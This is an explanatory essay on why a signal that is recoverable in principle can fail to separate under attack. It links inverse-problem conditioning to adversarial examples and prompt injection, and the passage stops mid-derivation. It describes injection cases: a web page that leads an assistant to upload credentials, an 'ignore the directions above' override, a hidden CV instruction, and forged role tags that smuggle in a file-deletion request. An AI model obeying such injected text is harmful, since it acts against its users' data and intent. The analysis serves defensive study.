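# Why a signal that can be recovered in principle may not be separable under attack

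## Recoverable signals, inverse problems and adversarial inputs

Assistants built on language models take in text from several sources, some of which should carry more authority than others. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. Software passes the page to the model between markers that label it as outside data, which the model should use as information and never follow as an order. The page contains one sentence instructing the assistant to upload a file of private credentials to a remote server, and the assistant uploads it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested several current models in this situation, and in some runs the model uploaded the file.

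The input included a correct label, and a short program could have used it to separate the page from the user's request without error. Image classifiers fail in a comparable way when someone alters a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. In both cases, the system receives enough information to tell two things apart but still confuses them when someone chooses the input to cause that mistake.

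One proposed explanation comes from the study of inverse problems in applied mathematics, which involve working backwards from measurements to their causes. Such a problem can have exactly one solution and still be impossible to solve usefully in practice, because tiny errors in the data make the answer badly wrong.

### Two voices and two microphones

Two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each voice is a channel, meaning a source of signal or text that a system should keep apart from others. The forward map is the process that turns the hidden signals into what the system observes, and here it consists of the room and the microphones. If the voices at some instant are s₁ and s₂, a simple model gives the two readings as

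x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

where each number a depends on the distance between one speaker and one microphone. A decoder is any rule, designed or learned, that works back from the readings to the voices. If the four numbers are known, decoding means solving two linear equations, as *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) points out. If they are unknown the task is harder but still possible: according to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), it is enough that the two sources are statistically independent and that at most one of them follows a bell curve.

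If the microphones are almost side by side, each might pick up its nearer speaker at strength 1.00 and the other at 0.99. When only the first person speaks, at volume 1, the readings are 1.00 and 0.99. When only the second speaks, at the same volume, they are 0.99 and 1.00. Any two different pairs of voices give different readings, so the voices can in principle be recovered from exact readings.

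Real data are not exact. An error of 0.01 on each microphone, downward on one and upward on the other, turns the first speaker into the second. If both errors point upward, each recovered voice changes by only about 0.005. The harm therefore depends on the direction of the error as well as its size, and an attacker can choose the direction. With errors of just 0.005, no decoder can reliably tell the speakers apart, because either speaker alone could produce the readings 0.995 and 0.995. Two channels are robustly separable if a decoder still separates them correctly after the worst change within the attacker's limits. These two voices are not robustly separable when an attacker can shift each reading by 0.005, although they can be recovered perfectly in principle.

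*Cocktails, but no party* (2018) describes a system that sends private audio to chosen spots in a room by filtering sound through several channels. The filters can in principle produce any target signal from bursts of noise. But when the system uses chopped-up speech instead, the equations come close to having no unique solution, and tiny changes in the room's acoustics cause large errors in what listeners hear.

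### Hadamard's conditions

The standard vocabulary for such failures goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In the form that Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, give, an inverse problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution exists for every possible observation.
2. The solution is unique.
3. The solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the observation makes only a small change in the answer.

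A problem is ill-posed if a solution does not exist, is not unique, or does not depend continuously on the data. Crediting all three conditions to Hadamard is slightly inaccurate. According to Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, Hadamard's 1902 paper asked only for existence and uniqueness, his 1923 work stressed continuity, and Richard Courant was the first to state all three together. *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge* (2005) also finds only two conditions in Hadamard's own definition.

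Hadamard gave the classic example of a problem with a unique but unstable solution, using Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures and electric potentials. The values along a line form a ripple of height 1/n, where n sets how tightly the waves are packed, and the solution starts out flat in the direction away from the line. Exactly one solution meets these conditions, and its height at distance y from the line is cosh(ny)/n, which grows roughly exponentially with y. For n = 20, the ripple is 0.05 high on the line, but the solution is more than ten million high at distance 1. As n increases, the ripple on the line shrinks towards zero while the solution at any fixed distance from the line grows without limit, so no level of measurement accuracy on the line can bound the error away from it.

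Differentiation, the example Bednarski and Roith work through, can also turn a small error in the observation into a large error in the recovered signal. The hidden signal is u, the observation is its running total, and the decoder recovers u by taking the slope. An error of δ sin(2πkx) in the observation has height δ for every k, but the resulting error in the recovered signal has height 2πkδ. With δ = 0.001 and k = 1,000, an error too small to see on a graph of the data becomes an error larger than 6.

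A computer stores a signal as a finite list of samples. Every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, so the problem formally satisfies the stability condition once it is sampled at N points. But Bednarski and Roith show that the worst-case growth of an error under the sampled decoder is greater than N − 1, so a finer grid makes this growth worse. Li (2026), in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, proves more generally that any invertible square system is well-posed in Hadamard's sense, and adds that it can remain ill-posed for practical purposes when its condition number, which bounds how far relative errors can grow, is large. Such a system is ill-conditioned, meaning that some clearly different signals give nearly equal observations. This is true of the side-by-side microphones, although their system is formally well-posed.

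Real systems are finite, so their stability is a matter of degree, and proving that the solution is unique or continuous settles little. Whether a signal remains separable under attack depends on how much the recovery process amplifies errors and how large an error the attacker can introduce.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found such a change for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich, although the changes were too faint for the eye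 to notice.

The comparison with random noise bears most directly on inverse problems because it shows that, as with the microphones, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, deliberately chosen changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

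*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing adversarial examples. That is fair for deep networks, but attacks on learning systems are older. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, cites a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments and argues that researchers working on deep networks rediscovered things that security researchers already knew.

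*Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, such as those from a medical scanner, and examines how robust those methods are to adversarial changes in the data. It concentrates on linear problems, where the forward map from image to measurements is often known from physics and can be used in calculations. A classifier that sorts animals has no such equation, so extending the explanation from scanners to classifiers requires an argument about what serves as the forward map.

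### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model obeys text from a less trusted source as if it came from a more trusted one. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, commenting on examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage was an instruction to ignore the directions above and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. A longer prompt that warned about such tricks did not prevent this. The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022).

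In the indirect form of the attack, the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The web page at the start of this section works the same way.

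Willison first thought of copying the fix for a similar attack on databases. With that fix, the programmer sends the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command. By April 2023 he had concluded that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with language models as they are built, because of how they receive text.

### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows the user's and the assistant's turns separately, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words. It then predicts the next token. The same sequence also contains the developer's standing instructions and any fetched web page.

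Role tags divide a language model's input into sections and mark whether each comes from the system (the developer's instructions), the user, a tool (including search results and web pages) or the model itself. The tags also rank the text. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool text as information rather than instructions. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this arrangement developed piecemeal. Around 2020, people typed speaker names into their prompts, as in a play script, because GPT-3 would then continue with an answer. In 2022, ChatGPT turned that habit into tags that software inserts. Developers later added tags for tools and for the model's private reasoning as needs arose. On commercial services, an outsider cannot create a real tag just by typing it, because the software breaks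 the imitation into ordinary characters.

The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or internal representation, which every layer recalculates using the tokens that came before. The hidden state holds what the network has computed so far about that token in its context, and later layers compute from it. If the network represents who wrote a sentence, that information has to be in the hidden states. Hidden states can be close together or far apart, whereas a tag is either present in the sequence or absent, so it makes sense to ask about small differences between hidden states.

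### The explanation and the order of the checks

The claim under test is that a system is fragile under attack because it is ill-conditioned. According to this claim, the system fails because its forward map sends some clearly different signals to almost the same observation, so a small, well-chosen change switches the decoder's answer from one signal to the other.

If the claim is right, the observations for the confused signals should lie close together, and successful attacks should push along the line between them. Replacing the decoder should not help much, because no decoder can restore a difference that the forward map has shrunk below the size of the error, unless it uses outside knowledge about which signals are likely. In the microphone example, the remedy is to move the microphones apart. If the observations instead lie far apart and the decoder uses the wrong part of them, ill-conditioning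 is the wrong diagnosis and better training might be enough.

At least two explanations of prompt injection rival the inverse-problem account. David C argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, so there is no boundary for an attack to break. Ye and colleagues argue that models do form an internal estimate of who is speaking, but base it more on writing style than on the tags. Neither explanation needs a small error that grows. Applying the inverse-problem account here also requires defining "small", since the author of a web page can write whole paragraphs, which would not ordinarily be called a small change.

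The checks are ordered so that each can save work on the next. The examiner first checks whether different signals always give different observations, because if they don't, no decoder can succeed and the analysis can stop. If they do, the examiner calculates how much the forward map allows an attacker's error to grow. A learned decoder can add weaknesses of its own, so it needs a separate test against small worst-case changes. Image classifiers have no written forward map, so the examiner looks inside the network for superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions, which forces the features' directions to overlap. Other causes of fragile classification can produce the same symptoms, and the examiner has to rule them out before attributing the fragility to overlap. With a language model, the examiner measures how the hidden states represent the source of a passage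 and then attacks the whole system, including with attacks adapted to its particular defence. The examiner chooses a repair last, because moving the microphones, retraining the decoder and removing an assistant's ability to send files fix different faults.

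## Checking whether the signal can be recovered at all

The first step is to check whether two different hidden signals ever give the same observation, because no decoder could tell such signals apart. Mathematicians call a forward map injective if different signals always give different observations, which means that its signals are recoverable in principle.

### Rank and null space

A linear forward map can be written as a matrix A, with one row for each measurement and one column for each hidden signal. Two vectors of hidden signals, s and t, give the same observation when As = At, or equivalently when A(s − t) = 0. Checking every pair of vectors therefore reduces to checking the null space of A, which is the set of all vectors that A maps to zero. If the null space contains only the zero vector, the hidden signals are recoverable in principle. If it contains a nonzero vector, adding that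 vector to s changes the hidden signals but not the observation.

The rank of A is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a linear combination of the others. The null space of A contains only the zero vector if and only if the rank equals the number of hidden signals.

Suppose the two microphones from the earlier example stand in the same spot, and the second is twice as sensitive as the first:

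x₁ = s₁ + s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + 2s₂

Voices at volumes 3 and 1 give the readings 4 and 8, and so do voices at volumes 2 and 2. The two columns of the mixing matrix are identical, so its rank is 1 and its null space contains every multiple of (1, −1). Raising one voice and lowering the other by the same amount therefore changes neither reading. The second microphone adds no information because its reading is always twice the first.

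The microphones that stood side by side pass the test. The columns of their matrix are (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), and neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. Three speakers with two microphones always fail if the voices can take any values, because a matrix with two rows cannot have rank 3.

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) states the same test in terms of information. An injective step keeps all the information a hidden state carries about the text, while a linear step with a nontrivial null space loses whatever lies in that space.

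The signals that actually occur may be recoverable even when a map does not allow recovery of arbitrary signals. For example, suppose a single microphone gives the reading x = s₁ + √2·s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the volumes of two sources. One reading cannot determine two arbitrary volumes, but if the volumes are always whole numbers, every pair gives a different reading because √2 is irrational. Even then, a small error in the reading can prevent recovery, since volumes of 99 and 0 give 99, while volumes of 0 and 70 give about 98.995. Language models are similar in that their input is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, not an arbitrary list of numbers.

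### Why different prompts give different hidden states

A language model could lose information when software turns text into tagged tokens or when the network turns those tokens into hidden states.

The network itself might discard the signal. Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position draws on itself and earlier positions through a weighted average called attention. Different inputs can produce the same average. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a standard size, which can turn many different vectors into the same one.

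Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the network as a whole nevertheless loses no information about the prompt, given some conditions on how it is built and trained. Their theorem concerns the last-token state, which is the hidden state at the prompt's final position that the model uses to predict the next token. If the network starts from random parameters and trains by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, any two different prompts within its length limit have different last-token states.

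The proof depends on the network being a real-analytic function of its parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it exactly near any point. Sums, products, exponentials and the smooth activation functions in most current models are real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

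For two different prompts, s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the network has parameters θ. The prompts collide, meaning they have the same last-token state, when h(θ) = 0. If the states differ for at least one setting of the parameters, h is not zero everywhere. Since h is real-analytic, the set of parameters that cause a collision then has zero volume.

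Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand. For prompts that end differently, they switch off the rest of the network so that the last state depends only on the last token and its position, and they give the two endings different values. For prompts that differ earlier, they set one attention head to attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ and copy the information there to the end.

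If the starting point is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, these two prompts therefore collide with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts within the length limit, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

Gradient descent has zero probability of moving the parameters into the collision set, which has no volume. Each step is a real-analytic map from old parameters to new ones. This map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume. The parameters therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, even if an adversary chooses the training examples in each batch.

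Someone who edits the parameters can still create a collision, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the network). The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports some collisions after rounding the hidden states to 4 bits.

The theorem's assumptions fit current models well but not completely. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 models and found all of them real-analytic. But several of these models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, also send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and that hard choice is not real-analytic. The theorem is also about gradient descent itself, whereas developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam. The case for real models therefore depends partly on experiments.

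### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and a mixed collection of text, and compared every pair, about 5 billion. They counted two states as colliding if every coordinate agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000. They found no collision in any model at any layer.

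Random prompts rarely resemble each other, so a second test focused on the prompts most likely to collide. The researchers took the ten prompts whose last-token states were closest to another prompt's, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, and again none collided. No search can cover all prompts. With Gemma's vocabulary, single-token prompts alone make over 34 billion pairs.

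Another of their experiments bears more directly on separating channels. They put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The model's next word was "dog" every time, but the last-token states still differed. So a state can carry information about its source that has no effect on the model's output.

### Rebuilding a prompt with SipIt

Injectivity guarantees that an answer exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SipIt, that finds it if someone has the network's parameters and the hidden states at every position of one layer.

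SipIt recovers the prompt one token at a time, which works because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. To find the first token, it computes the state that each candidate would produce and keeps the candidate whose state matches the observed one. It then does the same for the second token, and so on to the end. For a prompt of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size. In practice, SipIt tries the most likely candidates first, using the gradient of the mismatch to rank them.

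SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried the candidates in random order. It still returns the right prompt if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last-token state alone, although their theorem implies that this state identifies the whole prompt.

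Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts and recovered all of them. Their own decoder searches through continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end. It first recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of search steps and considering 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. Most mistakes involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens. The states contained the right answer even when the decoder missed it, so a decoder's failure is poor evidence that information is missing.

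The same gap appears when the observer sees only a model's outputs. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that, under mild conditions and with unlimited data, no other system prompt fits a model's responses as well as the one that produced them. They then told a model to love a particular animal and had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers. From the numbers alone, their method found a prompt naming the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods of other kinds never found one. The successful runs recovered only the gist of the prompt, not its wording.

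### The argument that separation is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They argue that if a network processes both trusted instructions and untrusted content, nothing inside it can guarantee perfect protection against prompt injection.

Their first step concerns an observer who sees a representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve is

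½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a representation can take only three values. Trusted text produces the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, while untrusted text produces the second with probability 0.3 and the third with probability 0.7. The TV is 0.7, and the lowest error rate is 0.15. The observer is always right about the first and third values, but the second turns up 30% of the time, and then the observer can only guess and is wrong half the time.

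The embeddings that enter the network are certain to overlap, because a word such as "the" has the same embedding in a system prompt and on a hostile web page. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

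After the first layers, though, each state also reflects the text before it, so the same word has different states in different contexts. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the distributions of these contextual states overlap. They argue that fully separated states would prevent a model from processing user input in the same space as instructions, but two sets of points can lie in the same space without sharing a point. They also measured the difference between the distributions in Llama 3.1 8B using maximum mean discrepancy. Unlike total variation distance, this statistic can be well below its maximum when two distributions do not overlap.

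The rest of the argument holds even if the observer guesses correctly. Untrusted text must affect the model's decisions through attention, or the model could not answer questions about it. An attacker can also express the same content in endless ways, such as in another language, in an encoding like base64, or with a meaningless suffix. Training covers only finitely many of these, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

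One step of the proof concludes that the model fails on some unseen version, when it has shown only that success on that version isn't guaranteed. The weaker claim that finite training alone cannot certify perfect protection still holds. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce a separation between the sources from their argument.

### Whether the two results conflict

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last-token state preserves the whole prompt, while Pant and colleagues argue that nobody can perfectly recover a text's source from such states. For assistants, the most important case is one where software puts a reserved role tag before every section and the attacker cannot produce such a tag. Neither group analyzes this case, and the argument below is an inference from combining their results.

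In this case the token sequence determines the source of each token, because the nearest preceding tag identifies it. The state at any position after the first layer of attention depends only on the tokens up to that position. It is therefore the last-token state of a shorter prompt, so the injectivity theorem applies to it. A prompt whose nearest tag marks the user and a prompt whose nearest tag marks a tool are different sequences, so their states differ. This holds for every such pair, so user text and tool text cannot produce the same state.

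The total variation distance is then exactly 1, and the lowest possible error rate is zero. This holds whatever words the attacker chooses, because no wording removes the tag. A known decoder achieves this error rate when given the exact states at every position. It runs SipIt to rebuild the tokens, then reads the nearest tag.

So the two results do not conflict. Pant and colleagues' formula is correct, but the overlap they assume is absent under these conditions, so the formula gives an error of zero. The assistant that uploaded the credentials had received the web page with a correct tool tag, so missing information does not explain what it did.

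The inference doesn't show how far apart the two sets of states are. They could be as close as 99 and 98.995 in the microphone example. A small error would then make them overlap, and the formula would again give a positive error rate. The inference also doesn't show that the difference affects whether the model obeys.

### When an attacker can forge the tags

Pant and colleagues consider role tags forgeable because the tags belong to the same vocabulary as ordinary text. Whether an attacker can produce one depends on how software processes the text before it reaches the network. In an example from Willison (2024), the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini by default turns the typed characters of the assistant's role tag into the reserved token, number 32001. With one option switched on, it turns the same characters into six ordinary tokens.

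If an attacker can forge tags, the first check fails before the network processes the input. Suppose a weather service returns a forecast and the user then asks the assistant to delete some files. Now suppose instead that the user asks for nothing, and the service's reply contains the forecast, a forged end to the tool section, a forged user tag and the request to delete the files. The two histories can produce exactly the same tokens, and the injectivity theorem doesn't help because it applies only to sequences that differ.

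Commercial services block such forgeries, but the default settings of open-weight models often allow them. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examined the tokenizers of 256 widely downloaded chat models. Every tokenizer that could be analysed turned typed control strings into the reserved tokens. The option that Willison describes affects only tokens that the developer has registered as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one unregistered control token. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found the same gap in 15 of 19 model versions, where the option missed 5 to 13 of the tokens that mark tool use.

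Filtering is another way to close the gap. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence that separates instructions from data with reserved tokens and deletes from the data any string that would produce one. This keeps the source recoverable, but the model may still not use it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), an imitation tag often works on a model even when the tokenizer has correctly split it into ordinary text.

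### Pasted text with no mark at the join

Sometimes there is no source tag to forge. Suppose a user asks for edits to a paragraph, pastes it, and then types a remark underneath. Even if the chat window detects the paste, it usually sends the model a single string that does not show where the pasted paragraph ends. The message would be identical if the remark had been the last line of the pasted paragraph. The forward map sends both histories to the same observation, so a decoder can only guess which is more likely.

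In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how often models guess wrong. They built 300 editing tasks from code, short and long prose, scientific writing and technical posts, and added a casual remark after each pasted text. They then checked whether the remark's content appeared in the edited text. In one case the remark was "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the technical question it was revising.

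All 20 models made this mistake. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which five of them made it when the remark was on the next line, when a blank line came before the remark, and when explicit markers surrounded the pasted text.

| Model | Next line | Blank line | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 |
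| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 |

The blank line did not significantly help any model, which is unsurprising because pasted text can also contain blank lines. Markers supply the missing information and significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models.

Missing information only partly explains the errors, however. The models received the same messages, but their error rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7%, so some guess much better than others. Even with markers in place, the models make some errors because they fail to use information that is there. The true rates may be higher, because Panthi and colleagues have not established how many cases their automatic scoring missed.

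A decoder that has to guess will rely on which kinds of text usually appear together, which can cause errors. When Panthi and colleagues replaced the casual remark with one that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after code, the error rate rose significantly in 17 models. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the coding tasks, it rose from 0% to 81%. The study had no attacker, but an attacker could imitate another source's style to be mistaken for it.

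Some software now records where typed and pasted text meet. Since September 2026, the chat box of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the VS Code editor has marked any paste with more than 800 characters or more than two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues counted 100 of their 300 examples that a length threshold like this would leave unmarked. Marking pastes also doesn't help when someone writes the whole message elsewhere, including the remark, and pastes it all at once.

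## Calculating how much an attacker's noise is amplified

When different signals always give different observations, the next step is to calculate how far an attacker can move the recovered signal with an error of a given size. For a linear forward map, the singular value decomposition gives this distance exactly.

### Two channels and 10,000 sensors

Suppose 10,000 sensors pick up two channels. When only the first channel is active, at strength 1, the sensors' readings form a list of 10,000 numbers, a₁. The second channel alone gives the list a₂. With strengths s₁ and s₂ and an error e, the observation is

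x = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + e

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Both a₁ and a₂ have length 1, so a typical reading is about 0.01. Their inner product, the sum of the products of matching readings, is 0.9998. For lists of length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the two directions are only about 1.1 degrees apart. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the channels are recoverable in principle. But the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, while the observations they produce are only √(2 − 2 × 0.9998) = 0.02 apart.

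The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the space of signals that the forward map sends to perpendicular directions in the space of observations. The map stretches or shrinks each direction by a factor, its singular value. In the notation of Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, the map sends v to σu, where v and u are directions of length 1 and σ is the singular value. In this example, one signal direction is (1, 1)/√2, in which the two channels rise together. The other is (1, −1)/√2, in which one rises as the other falls. Their singular values are

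σ₁ = length of (a₁ + a₂)/√2 = √(1 + 0.9998) ≈ 1.414
σ₂ = length of (a₁ − a₂)/√2 = √(1 − 0.9998) ≈ 0.014

The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, about 100. The sensors respond strongly when both channels get louder, but they shrink a change in the difference between the channels, which is the weak direction, to about one seventieth of its size.

The usual decoder is least squares, which picks the strengths whose predicted readings come closest to the actual ones. *On the filtering effect of iterative regularization algorithms for linear least-squares problems* (2013) gives the formula for its answer, which for two channels is

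recovered signal = true signal + (u₁·e / σ₁)v₁ + (u₂·e / σ₂)v₂

where u·e is the part of the error that lies along u. An error of length δ along u therefore becomes an error of length δ/σ in the recovered signal. The noise amplification is about 71 in the weak direction and about 0.7 in the strong one.

Suppose an attacker can add noise of length 0.01. This moves the decoder's output by about 0.71 if the noise is in the weak direction, compared with about 0.007 in the strong direction. If only the first channel is active, the attacker can make the decoder return (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), so the output no longer shows which channel is active.

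The condition number measures how much the relative error can grow. If both channels are active at strength 1, the observation has length 2, and the attacker's noise, of length 0.01, is 0.5% of it. The recovered signal has length 1.41, so an error of 0.71 is 50% of it, a hundred times the relative size of the noise. But the condition number alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. If every sensor became ten times more sensitive, the condition number would stay at 100, but the same noise could move the answer by only 0.07. The examiner therefore needs the smallest singular value and the limit on the attacker's noise, measured in the same units.

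### Why random tests miss the weak direction

Random noise of the same length does far less harm. On average, its squared length spreads evenly over 10,000 perpendicular directions, so the part along any one is typically 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001. The weak direction amplifies this to about 0.007, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. Both the attack and the random noise change a typical sensor's reading by about 0.0001, or 1%. But the attacker's changes follow the pattern of a₁ − a₂ across all the sensors, so their effects add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

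The factor of 100 between aimed and random noise comes from the number of sensors. It equals the condition number only because of the figures chosen here. With two microphones, aimed noise would typically be only √2 times as harmful as random noise, however high the condition number, and a few trials with random noise would reveal the problem.

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that linear classifiers have a similar gap. They compared the length of the shortest change that flips a classifier's label with the length random noise needs to flip it with some small probability. For a fixed probability, the ratio of the noise length to the shortest length grows as the square root of the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and a probability of 1%, their bounds put the ratio between about 31 and 69. The ratio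 is below 100, the square root of 10,000, because random noise sometimes has an unusually large component in the direction that flips the label most easily.

An examiner who tests with random noise may therefore see nothing wrong. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, considered a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. They showed that a random change drawn from a ball of radius δ around the point crosses the boundary with probability at most

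½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. In the two-channel example, a decoder that names the louder channel has a flat boundary, and the observation of the first channel alone is 0.01 away from it. For random noise of length up to 0.1, ten times what the attacker needs, the formula gives a probability below one in 10²². A million random trials would almost certainly find no mistake.

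Sutton and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers. For each image that an attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the shortest attack they had found. The table gives results on test images. Except for ImageNet, the figures are medians over two-class tasks.

| Images and network | Inputs | Flipped by an attack | Of these, flipped by random noise up to 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
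|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

On ImageNet, which has by far the most inputs, even random noise ten times as long as an attack rarely changed the label in 2,000 attempts. Adding random noise to the training images did little to protect the networks. On CIFAR-10, it left them about as easy to attack and considerably less accurate.

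A large gap between the effects of aimed and random noise does not by itself show that a problem is ill-conditioned. If a₁ and a₂ were perpendicular, both singular values would be 1 and the problem would be as well-conditioned as possible. Aimed noise of length 0.01 would then move the answer by 0.01, still about 70 times as far as the roughly 0.00014 from random noise of the same length. The gap comes from the large number of sensors, and the small singular value makes the aimed noise harmful enough to matter.

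### An ill-conditioned problem and an unstable decoder

In the example, the attacker's shift of 0.71 comes from the problem rather than the decoder. As with the microphones, either channel alone could produce the halfway observation, which is 0.01 away from both a₁ and a₂. The two signals are 1.41 apart, so any single answer is at least 0.71 away from one of them. Least squares is never off by more than 0.71 with noise of this length, so no other decoder has a better worst case.

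Clason proves a general version of this limit. The worst-case error of any regularisation method, meaning a decoder designed to limit noise amplification, is at least the length of the longest signal whose observation is no longer than the noise. In the example, that signal is (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71 and an observation of length 0.01. Noise can cancel this observation completely, so the decoder receives the same input as it would if there were no signal or noise.

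Outside knowledge helps only if it rules out one of the candidates. Knowing that exactly one channel is active at strength 1 does not help, because both candidates meet that condition. Checking whether the readings look plausible doesn't help either, because the halfway observation is exactly what the sensors would record if both channels were active at strength 0.5. Random noise is easier to notice because nearly all of it lies outside the plane that contains a₁ and a₂, and no combination of the channels could produce that part.

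A different system can fail by the same amount because of its decoder. Suppose the first channel gives a reading of 0.01 at all 10,000 sensors, while the second gives 0.01 at half of them and −0.01 at the other half. The two lists have length 1 and are perpendicular, so their observations are 1.41 apart. Now suppose the decoder uses only one sensor from each half, with readings x₁ and x₂, and computes

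s₁ = 50(x₁ + x₂)
s₂ = 50(x₁ − x₂)

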